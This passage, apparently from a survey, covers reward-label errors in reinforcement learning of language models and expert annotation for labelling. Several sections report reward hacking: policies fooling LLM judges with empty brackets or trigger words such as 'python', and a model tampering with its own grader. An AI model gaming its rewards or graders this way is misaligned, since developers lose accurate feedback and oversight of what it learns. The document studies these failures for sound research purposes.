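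The judge's better accuracy did not protect against these answers because the accuracy test included nothing like them. Huang and colleagues had measured precision and recall on the work of a competent reasoning model, which doesn't answer mathematics problems with a bracket. The policy samples many answers at random, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If seven out of eight answers to a hard problem fail and the eighth is a bracket that the judge accepts, GRPO gives the bracket an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.6. The same bracket also earns rewards on other problems, unlike an incorrect program that happens to pass three particular tests. In the terms of the previous section, the judge had introduced an exploitable error into a checker that had almost none.

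It is less clear why the policy exploited this judge and not the others. In a separate test, the researchers gave judges 13 types of fake answer to 471 problems. Empty symbols fooled R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B in 29.5% of cases and the untrained version in 23.6%. Further training had made the judge more vulnerable to some tricks but less vulnerable to gibberish, for which its error rate fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the untrained judge. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same base model exploited the trained judge on all three datasets. The prompts may have contributed, because the one for untrained judges included an instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings, while trained judges got a different prompt that included the original problem. But general-verifier was also a trained judge, and the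 policy didn't exploit it.

A judge that replies without writing out its reasoning may be safer. xVerify-3B-Ia, one such judge, accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers in the six main categories. When Huang and colleagues used it for training on DeepScaleR, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They argue that a judge that reasons in text can be misled by its own intermediate steps, and that training on a yes-or-no decision teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features. This fits the results, but xVerify also differs from the other judges in size and training data. Training with a judge that resists tricks also doesn't always produce a much better policy. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, yet the policy trained on its verdicts scored only 0.8 points higher.

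## How wrong labels change what a model learns

Huang and colleagues replaced a judge with a more accurate one and got a worse policy, so an error rate measured before training can be a poor predictor of the result. When errors are random, however, the rate mostly determines the result. Random errors are also the only kind with a worked-out theory.

### Random errors

Suppose a label source gives 1 to the answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, with a false positive rate of $a$ and a false negative rate of $b$. A good answer then earns $1-b$ on average, and a bad one earns $a$. The gap between them is

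$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, good answers get an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.2, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Only the gap matters, because training compares answers to the same prompt, so a constant added to every reward cancels out.

When $J$ is 0, good and bad answers receive the same reward on average. This is true of a coin toss ($a = b = 0.5$), but also of a source that accepts 90% of all answers regardless of quality. If 90% of the policy's answers are good, that source labels 82% of them correctly, yet the policy learns nothing. When $J$ is negative, bad answers receive more reward than good ones on average, and training makes the policy worse.

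A flipped label on a preference pair pushes the policy towards the worse answer as hard as a correct label pushes it towards the better one. If a label flips with probability $e$, the average push towards the better answer is $(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$ of its full strength, which is 0.8 for $e = 0.1$ and zero for $e = 0.5$. Flips also limit how far a Bradley–Terry reward model can separate two answers. With 10% flips, the best-fitting score gap is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.2. The better answer still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

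GRPO adds a complication, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and wrong labels change that too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the gap between the average advantages of good and bad answers in a large group:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{bad}] = \frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of answers that the source accepts. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$ again, if half the answers are good, $q$ is 0.55 and the gap is 1.41, compared with 2 for perfect labels, a loss of 30%. If only one answer in ten is good, $q$ is 0.27 and the gap is 1.58 instead of 3.33, a loss of more than half. On hard prompts, most of the accepted answers are bad (two thirds in this case), so the same error rates reduce the gap more.

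The derivation assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of passing and every good answer the same chance of failing, regardless of the prompt or the answer's content. It also assumes large groups, small updates, and a policy that sometimes gets the answer right, since training can't strengthen an answer that never appears. Under these conditions, bad answers disappear whenever $J$ is positive, so errors affect the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. If the developers add a KL penalty, random errors also lower the final accuracy, because the policy settles where the effect of the rewards balances the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a smaller $J$ weakens the effect of the rewards.

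### Testing the prediction

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems, with eight answers per group and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped unit-test verdicts and ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
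|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of learning every time. It is less certain that errors change only the speed of learning. All runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind, and the researchers say they can't tell where the curves would have ended.

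False positives also harm training more than false negatives at the same $J$. The formula for the advantage gap explains this better than the late-training formulas that Rad and colleagues connect it with, which predict faster convergence when there are no false negatives. With 13% good answers and $J = 0.3$, the gap in a large group is 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if all are false positives. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, but false negatives still leave the larger gap. Once the policy solves more than half the problems, false positives leave the larger gap, so the extra harm from random false positives may be specific to hard problems.

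Lv and colleagues flipped labels by question, so that for some questions correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B, trained with 40% of the questions flipped, rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% for correct labels, even though $J$ over the whole dataset was only 0.2. With half the questions flipped, $J$ was 0 and the policy didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ was still 0.4, so a positive $J$ doesn't guarantee that a model will learn.

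Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied how errors cluster as well as how often they occur. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP tasks and measured its average test score on 90 others. In their main experiment, they flipped every test result for every answer in a group at once, with probability $p$. Such a flip exactly reverses the group's advantages, so the average push is $1-2p$ times the clean one, as it is for pairs. Scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% from clean training for flip rates up to 20%. They were about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the 95% confidence interval at a flip rate of 20% runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

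Flipping the labels of single answers did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, single-answer flips left the final score at 86.3% (based on only two runs), compared with 88.3% for whole-group flips and 88.4% for clean training. This may be partly because, when all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, a single answer wrongly marked correct gets a large advantage. With a false positive rate of 10%, 57% of such groups contain at least one of these errors. If all eight verdicts flip together, every answer passes and every advantage is zero.

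These experiments made learning easier than it would be with a real checker. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up again in training, so the errors could average out, whereas a program that misjudges a certain kind of answer repeats the mistake every time. They also added no errors to the penalty for missing code blocks, so the policy got some correct feedback even at a flip rate of 50%.

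When a judge that predicts test results replaced the tests, the outcome depended heavily on the judge. The policy finished at 86.9% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% while the judge's scores kept rising. There was only one run for each judge, but this pattern is what one would expect if the policy had learned to exploit an error in the smaller judge.

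### Errors that the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced such errors on purpose. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task where a program can always tell whether the answer is right. Training ran for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four sampled answers to each problem. In each run, they added one kind of error to the checker and tracked true accuracy separately. The table shows the percentage of new problems that the models solved on the first attempt.

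| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of bad answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of good answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects good answers that contain `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts results within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
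| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly had the mild effect that the theory predicts, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half its good answers. Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected answers that contained `\[`, a LaTeX marker for a formula, the policy stopped using the marker. In an extreme version, the checker rejected everything in English, so its false negative rate began close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the sums, but later than usual. A policy can adapt like this only if some answers earn a reward, so it has nothing to learn from in a field where the checker rejects every answer.

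Systematic false positives were far worse. With the 10% tolerance, the checker accepted nearly every answer by about step 50. When every answer in a group passes, each answer's advantage is zero, so training stalled with the policy giving answers that were close but often wrong.

"Certainly" led to a similar plateau. The policy put the word in front of an otherwise normal calculation. Correct work still had an advantage over incorrect work as long as some answers lacked the word. Once nearly all answers contained it, correct and incorrect answers passed alike, and accuracy stopped rising.

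The word "python" led to collapse because, along with it, the policy wrote Python code that it could not run and made up the output. At the start of training, a step-by-step calculation earned a reward only about one time in five, because the policy usually got the sum wrong, while an answer with Python code earned one every time. Training therefore favoured the code, and the policy stopped calculating step by step.

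The theory of random errors doesn't predict this collapse. If a checker makes only false positives, then $b = 0$ and $J = 1 - a$, which can't be negative, so the theory predicts slow learning or no learning. It fails here because it assumes that all bad answers are equally likely to pass, while the policy can shift towards the ones that always pass.

Egashira and colleagues propose a measure of whether a trigger goes with good or bad work, which they call its conditional advantage:

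$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

Here $A^*$ is the advantage that a correct checker would give, and the average runs over the sampled answers that contain the trigger $t$. $C(t)$ is positive if answers with the trigger are better than average. To test the measure, they trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

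| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrases "to the result" and "Reason step by" were about equally common at the start, but the run with "to the result" ended in a plateau and the run with "Reason step by" collapsed. In the first run, the policy wrote the phrase while adding numbers correctly. In the second, it learned to repeat the prompt, which contained the phrase, over and over without answering. "Let me verify" and "Add the first" were rarer. "Let me verify" mostly accompanied wrong answers, so ordinary rewards for correct sums eliminated it before the policy could exploit it. "Add the first" accompanied correct answers, became more common along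 with them, and led to a plateau.

In another experiment, a lower error rate also didn't lead to better policies. The researchers limited the 10% tolerance to one side, so that the checker accepted wrong results only above the right one, or only below it. This checker made fewer errors at the start than the two-sided one, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. One-sided errors probably teach the policy to aim too high or too low, whereas two-sided errors reward it for being roughly right.

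The outcome also depends on which answers the policy is likely to produce. A version of Qwen that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the checker's error did no harm. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, the base models didn't exploit it, probably because calculating correctly soon earned more reward. The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but all the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with invented errors. Developers also can't calculate $C(t)$ without a correct checker and a guess at the trigger.

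Using the correct checker on one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Models that can modify the program that grades them show the same behaviour even without a planted error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, ended up tampering with its grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. Earlier, it had tried to tamper, failed, and gone back to ordinary solutions for a while, so an early check could have missed the problem.

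### Weak tests and wrong reference answers

A systematic false positive isn't always exploitable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi report that MBPP's weak tests raised a policy's training reward by 8.37 points, but its accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. The amount of wrongly rewarded code didn't grow over 800 steps. Each wrong program passes only one task's tests, so the policy has no common trigger to learn.

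Wrong reference answers do the most harm when the policy tends to make the same mistakes. On a prompt with a wrong reference answer, $b$ is 1 and $J$ is $-a$, which is clearly negative if the policy often gives that same wrong answer.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose reference answers were the model's own mistakes, after removing supposed mistakes that turned out to be correct. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct references on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME competition problems and 8.5 lower on AMC competition problems. The trained model did no better than one rewarded for any boxed answer, right or wrong. It also did worse than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each problem, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

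During training, this policy earned a 149% higher average reward than the policy with correct references, so anyone choosing between the runs by reward alone would have picked the wrong one. The reward was probably higher because the policy already tended to make these mistakes and had little to learn to repeat them.

Averaged over the benchmarks, the damage grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as references, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Nearly every answer fails in that setting, but a single chance match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.9, and a few such matches may be enough to pull the policy away from sensible answers.

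Real annotation errors had a similar effect. The researchers took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Gains from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to its answers, and it improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500. Correct rewards gave 29.1 points. This seems to contradict all of the above, because random rewards have a $J$ of 0 and should have made the policy drift without improving. However, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

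There are three competing explanations. The first involves a limit on how much an update can change the policy, which GRPO inherits from PPO. Without this limit, random rewards would push the policy equally in all directions and cancel out. The limit blocks some pushes more than others, which may leave a net push towards what the policy already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code, which seems to help on these problems. If this explanation is right, the habit that ruined Egashira and colleagues' policies helped here because its conditional advantage differs between models and tasks.

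The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training might have helped it recall answers, and on a benchmark it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third explanation is the model's strength. Supporters of this explanation calculate that the bias from the update limit is too small to matter, and they find gains in models outside the Qwen family.

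Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. The second explanation best accounts for the lack of gains on AIME 2025, but it doesn't account for the gains in other model families. Whichever explanation is right, a Qwen model's improvement on MATH-500 is weak evidence that the labels it was trained on were good.

### Good enough or destructive?

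Zhu and Kang call imperfect labels destructive, while Plesner and colleagues consider them good enough. Gupta and Joshi reconcile these views by distinguishing between types of error. Randomly flipped labels partly cancel out, but wrong reference answers drawn from the mistakes of the model being trained all push it in the same direction. Zhu and Kang similarly object that the random flips in Lv and colleagues' work don't resemble the errors of a fixed program with a wrong answer key.

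The losses measured by Lv and colleagues and by Zhu and Kang are closer than their descriptions suggest. Lv's policy lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions. In Zhu and Kang's tests with 50% wrong references, five modified versions of GRPO did about as well as the plain version and finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. Lv and colleagues stressed how much the policy had gained from its starting score of 4.82%, while Zhu and Kang measured the distance from the best attainable result. A model that reaches 72% as quickly as Lv's did probably already knew much of the mathematics and needed to learn the expected answer format, which even poor labels can teach.

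The harm from wrong labels also depends on the training set-up. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, purely random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, and it left out the usual limit on updates. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test. A developer with plenty of computing power can therefore tolerate many errors if they are random, but when computing power is limited or the errors follow the policy's existing tendencies, it is worth removing errors even if they affect only 10% of labels.

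### Correcting for known error rates

If the developers know the error rates, they can try to compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two ways to do so. The backward correction replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Good answers then average 1 and bad ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But the correction divides by $J$, so it becomes unstable when $J$ is small. With $a = b = 0.45$, the two rewards are 5.5 and −4.5, and every wrong verdict causes a large update in the wrong direction.

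The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by $b$ and the update for a rejected one by $b - 1$, which are 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. The average multiplier is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$ for good answers and $0.2 \times 0.1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = -0.7$ for bad ones. The gap is again $J$, so the policy moves in the right direction on average, entirely by making bad answers less likely. In experiments, the forward correction was much less sensitive than the backward one to wrong estimates of the rates.

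Ordinary GRPO would cancel the backward correction when it normalises the rewards. If two of four answers pass, the passing answers get an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or the corrected 1.14 and −0.29. Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections after the point where GRPO would normalise.

To estimate $b$ during training, they send a random sample of the rejected answers to TinyV, Xu and colleagues' small judge. Suppose the checker accepts 500 answers and rejects 1,500. If TinyV reviews 150 of the rejections and overturns 5, then about 50 of the 1,500 rejections are probably wrong. Adding those 50 to the 500 accepted answers gives 550 correct answers, so $b$ is roughly 50/550, or 9%. This assumes TinyV's verdicts are correct, and any wrong answers it accepts inflate the estimate.

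With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points in four models. Letting TinyV overturn the checker's rejections, without the correction, produced worse results than the checker alone in three of the four models. This conflicts with the gains Xu and colleagues reported.

The corrections helped far more in a test with artificial errors that depended on the format of the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from the corrections themselves. Egashira and colleagues point out that such a correction amounts to a change in the learning rate, since random errors shrink the average update without changing its direction. Both corrections also bypass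 GRPO's normalisation, and the reported comparison doesn't include a run that bypasses it without either correction.

Published error figures can't always be used to calculate $J$. Gupta and Joshi quote figures from Cai and colleagues for a judge on MATH-500, 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. These are apparently shares of all 500 answers, whereas $a$ is a share of the bad answers and $b$ a share of the good ones. Using them as $a$ and $b$ would give a $J$ of 0.50, but if 300 of the answers were bad and 200 good, $a$ would be 56%, $b$ would be 40.5% and $J$ would be only 0.035. The 10.4% false negatives for a rule-based checker on the same problems is apparently also a share of all the answers, so the checker's false negative rate among good answers must be higher.

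Even with the right rates, the corrections work only for the errors they assume. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true share of wrong references, and it did no better than plain GRPO. On the original BIRD examples, it left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected data. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable error. There is little reason to expect either to work, because both treat all accepted answers alike, so an answer that passes because it contains "python" gets the same credit as a correct sum.

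## Labels from human experts

Lawyers and doctors can judge things a program can't, such as whether a contract clause protects the client or whether advice to a worried parent is safe. But their labels are slow and expensive to collect, and two experts in the same field often disagree.

### What experts provide

Developers most often ask experts to choose between two answers, and sometimes to say how strongly they prefer the one they chose. Developers also ask for scores, but experts use scales in very different ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements about aesthetic quality, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

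If one expert scores a whole group of answers, the expert's strictness cancels out because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But if a strict expert scores some of the answers and a lenient one scores the rest, the difference in strictness looks like a difference in quality. Comparing answers in pairs avoids this problem. In the aesthetic study, each annotator's ranking was also closer to the group's consensus when it came from pairs rather than scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one, was between 0.78 and 0.92 for pairs and between 0.71 and 0.87 for scores.

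Labels on individual steps show where an argument went wrong. The best-known collection is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Annotators marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. When choosing among many sampled solutions to each test problem, a reward model trained on these labels picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final results. Since then, developers have come to rely less on step labels and more on checkers in mathematics. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek listed step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because steps are hard to define and to label reliably on a large scale.

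Experts also write problems with reference answers, which a checker can use without further help from the experts. They write rubrics too, which are lists of criteria that a judge can apply to answers no expert has seen. A mistake in a reference answer or rubric can affect every label produced using it.

### One labelling job

A developer that wants labels for answers to parents who ask about a sick child might recruit physicians through Mercor, a firm that supplies experts to the large AI companies. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, applicants first have a video interview with an AI, and a few have to share their screens. Once hired, they install time-tracking software, which Mercor uses to check that they work during the hours they bill and don't have a language model write their critiques. It has caught some of them using a language model this way, which would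 leave the developer paying an expert's rate for a language model's label.

The developer also has to write instructions, which might specify that the reader has no medical training, that safety matters more than completeness, and what to do if the question omits the child's age. Instructions can easily push annotators towards the result the developer hopes for. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, therefore asked participants for their overall preference without suggesting that personalised answers were better.

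Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes how the labelling works. Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, asks the model questions based on cases from her own practice, some in a patient's words and some in medical jargon. She looks for replies that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe, and rewrites them. Mercor's experts grade replies with a rubric they create after consulting others in their field.

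The developer then discards unusable labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose participants were not experts, dropped 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

Two physicians can label the same answers, with an adjudicator settling their disagreements. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, the two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items for which both had seen identical text, which left about 220 items for the adjudicator. The adjudicated labels matched one physician's labels about 86% of the time and the other's about 90%. If the adjudicated labels are right, a single physician would have mislabeled roughly 10% to 14% of the items. However, the adjudicator's decision is also an opinion, and an error that both physicians made would probably go uncorrected.

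### Pay and scale

In October 2026, recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney 400 dollars an hour and physicists 170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Those rates are high for the industry. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Mercor advertises 110 to 250 dollars an hour for doctors and 60 to 150 for lawyers. Mercor says its own average is 111 dollars and the average for AI trainers in general is 31. Actual pay can be much lower than advertised. The Dagens PS article cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that promised at least 26 euros an hour for labelling in Swedish, but workers said they earned as little as 3.

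Mercor's chief executive told CNN in February that the firm was paying out more than 1 million dollars a day. Dagens PS later found that Mercor's website put the figure at more than 4 million. It also cites the chief executive telling the magazine *Fast Company* that the network includes over 100,000 experts. At 111 dollars an hour, 4 million dollars buys about 36,000 hours, or a full day's work for about 4,500 people. Most of the network's experts must therefore work only occasionally.

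### How often experts agree

HealthBench, the benchmark behind the Japanese version, includes many physicians' verdicts on whether a model's reply meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 such cases, most judged by two physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5%. They point out that doctors also disagree in ordinary practice. Pathologists who interpreted breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time, but only 48% on borderline cases.

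The best comparison between fields comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Three experts labelled each of its 5,651 pairs of research reports. The table includes the physicians from *JHealthBench-L*.

| Material | Agreement between two experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Medical replies, by criterion | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| Research reports, all topics | 71.4% | 0.43 |
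| Law and regulation | – | 0.50 |
| Science and technology | – | 0.48 |
| Daily life | – | 0.37 |
| Arts | – | 0.35 |

Even in law and science, a kappa of about 0.5 means that the experts covered only half the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

The study of research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on its labels, but a model could do better. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, and on the rest they split two to one. A model that always chose the majority's answer would agree with a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time ($0.578 + 0.422 \times 2/3$). Two experts agree less often because either may be in the minority.

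### Experts and crowd workers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowd labels in MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers labelled each of 10,461 pairs. "Expert" has a looser meaning here than in medicine or law. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), MultiPref's annotators were recruited on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and their expertise was determined by their education.

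The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, counting a tie as a third possible verdict. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and the crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

This doesn't prove that experts look for different things. Suppose that all four annotators have the same standards, that there are no ties, and that each annotator independently chooses the worse answer 18% of the time. Two annotators then agree on the better answer in 67% of cases and on the worse one in 3%. Among the pairs where both groups are unanimous, the groups would choose opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance. Comparing two separate groups of experts would help settle this. The closest comparison in Jha's data is between the researchers who built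 another benchmark and the experts they recruited. Those two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of pairs.

Averages can hide such disagreements. Expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. Jha calculates that with ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% probability of at least one changing places. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so an unchanged ranking is weak evidence about the quality of its training data. Jha did not train a reward model to test this. He found that three language models used as judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

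### Errors in expert-made reference answers

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined questions that other experts had written. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, they judged that 86 of 202 text-only questions (43%) had benchmark errors. They attributed only 8 of the 98 rejected questions to mistakes by the model. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, they found errors in 30 questions and repaired 29 of those.

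The way developers collect hard questions may partly explain such high rates. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's experts write problems hard enough to make the model fail, and Humanity's Last Exam also screened its questions against leading models. A question with a wrong reference answer nearly always passes this screening. Suppose experts submit 1,000 problems, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the model solves 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 95 sound problems and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34%.

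Statistics can help reviewers find these errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flags questions on which models' successes and failures don't fit the pattern of the other questions, and has an expert review the 50 most suspicious. In one benchmark, this uncovered 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Suppose two physicians disagree about an answer that tells a parent to wait a day before seeing a doctor about a child's fever. If the question says the child is six weeks old and one physician overlooked this, that physician made a mistake, because a fever at that age needs prompt medical attention. If the question gives no age, each physician may be right about the child they imagined, and the developer should add an age to the question. If both know the child is four years old and otherwise well,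 but one still advises more caution, they have a difference of opinion.

Borgohain and Mariathas found evidence that physicians disagree more when information is missing. Other physicians had separately tagged some of the HealthBench questions for uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for questions with missing context or ambiguous wording as for questions with no uncertainty. The odds were unchanged for questions that medicine has not settled, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

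Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained little of the variation in verdicts. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases. This share combines lasting differences of opinion about a case with momentary slips, and separating the two would require the same physicians to label the same cases twice.

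*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten of its non-expert participants repeat comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If each participant has a fixed preference and departs from it at random with probability $e$ in each session, their two choices match with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which is 0.68 for $e = 0.2$. By the formula for flipped pairs, such labels would push a policy towards the preferred answers 60% as strongly as labels without errors.

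Collecting more votes reduces the effect of random mistakes, but when experts really disagree, taking a majority vote or an average discards information. For example, if six experts want brief medical answers and four want thorough ones, a majority vote records only the preference for brief answers.

| Answer | Score from each of the six | Score from each of the four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
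| Brief | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Thorough | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Brief with one warning | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In pairwise votes, the brief answer beats each of the others by six to four, but the brief answer with a warning has the highest average score. The votes don't measure how strongly the minority objects, and the average doesn't show that there are two groups. If the developers publish only combined labels, nobody can identify the groups later. Jha had to leave out HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, for this reason. Mercor had a similar problem when it hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to make a model funnier. Its chief executive told CNN that humour varies by region, so the firm would need experts who know what counts as funny in each.

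### Pairs and rubrics in legal work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether attorneys recognise quality better by comparing two documents or by scoring one against a rubric. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents from prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. Each prompt set the same level for six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions of each document at each level.

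The 51 attorneys had a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between two methods from one task to the next. With one method, they saw a document from each level and chose the better one in each of the three pairs. With the other, they scored all three documents using the rubric that legal experts had written for the task. They made 1,530 choices and gave 1,539 scores.

| | Pairs | Rubrics |
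|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap is much wider in the first row because the rank correlation combines many attorneys' judgements. Attorneys made about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice independently has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, the majority of 17 matches it 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority would match it only 64% of the time. A reward model often learns from a single label per pair, so the second row is a better guide to the quality of such data. An attorney's choice matched the majority of the other attorneys in only 66.2% of cases, although the attorneys usually saw different versions of the documents.

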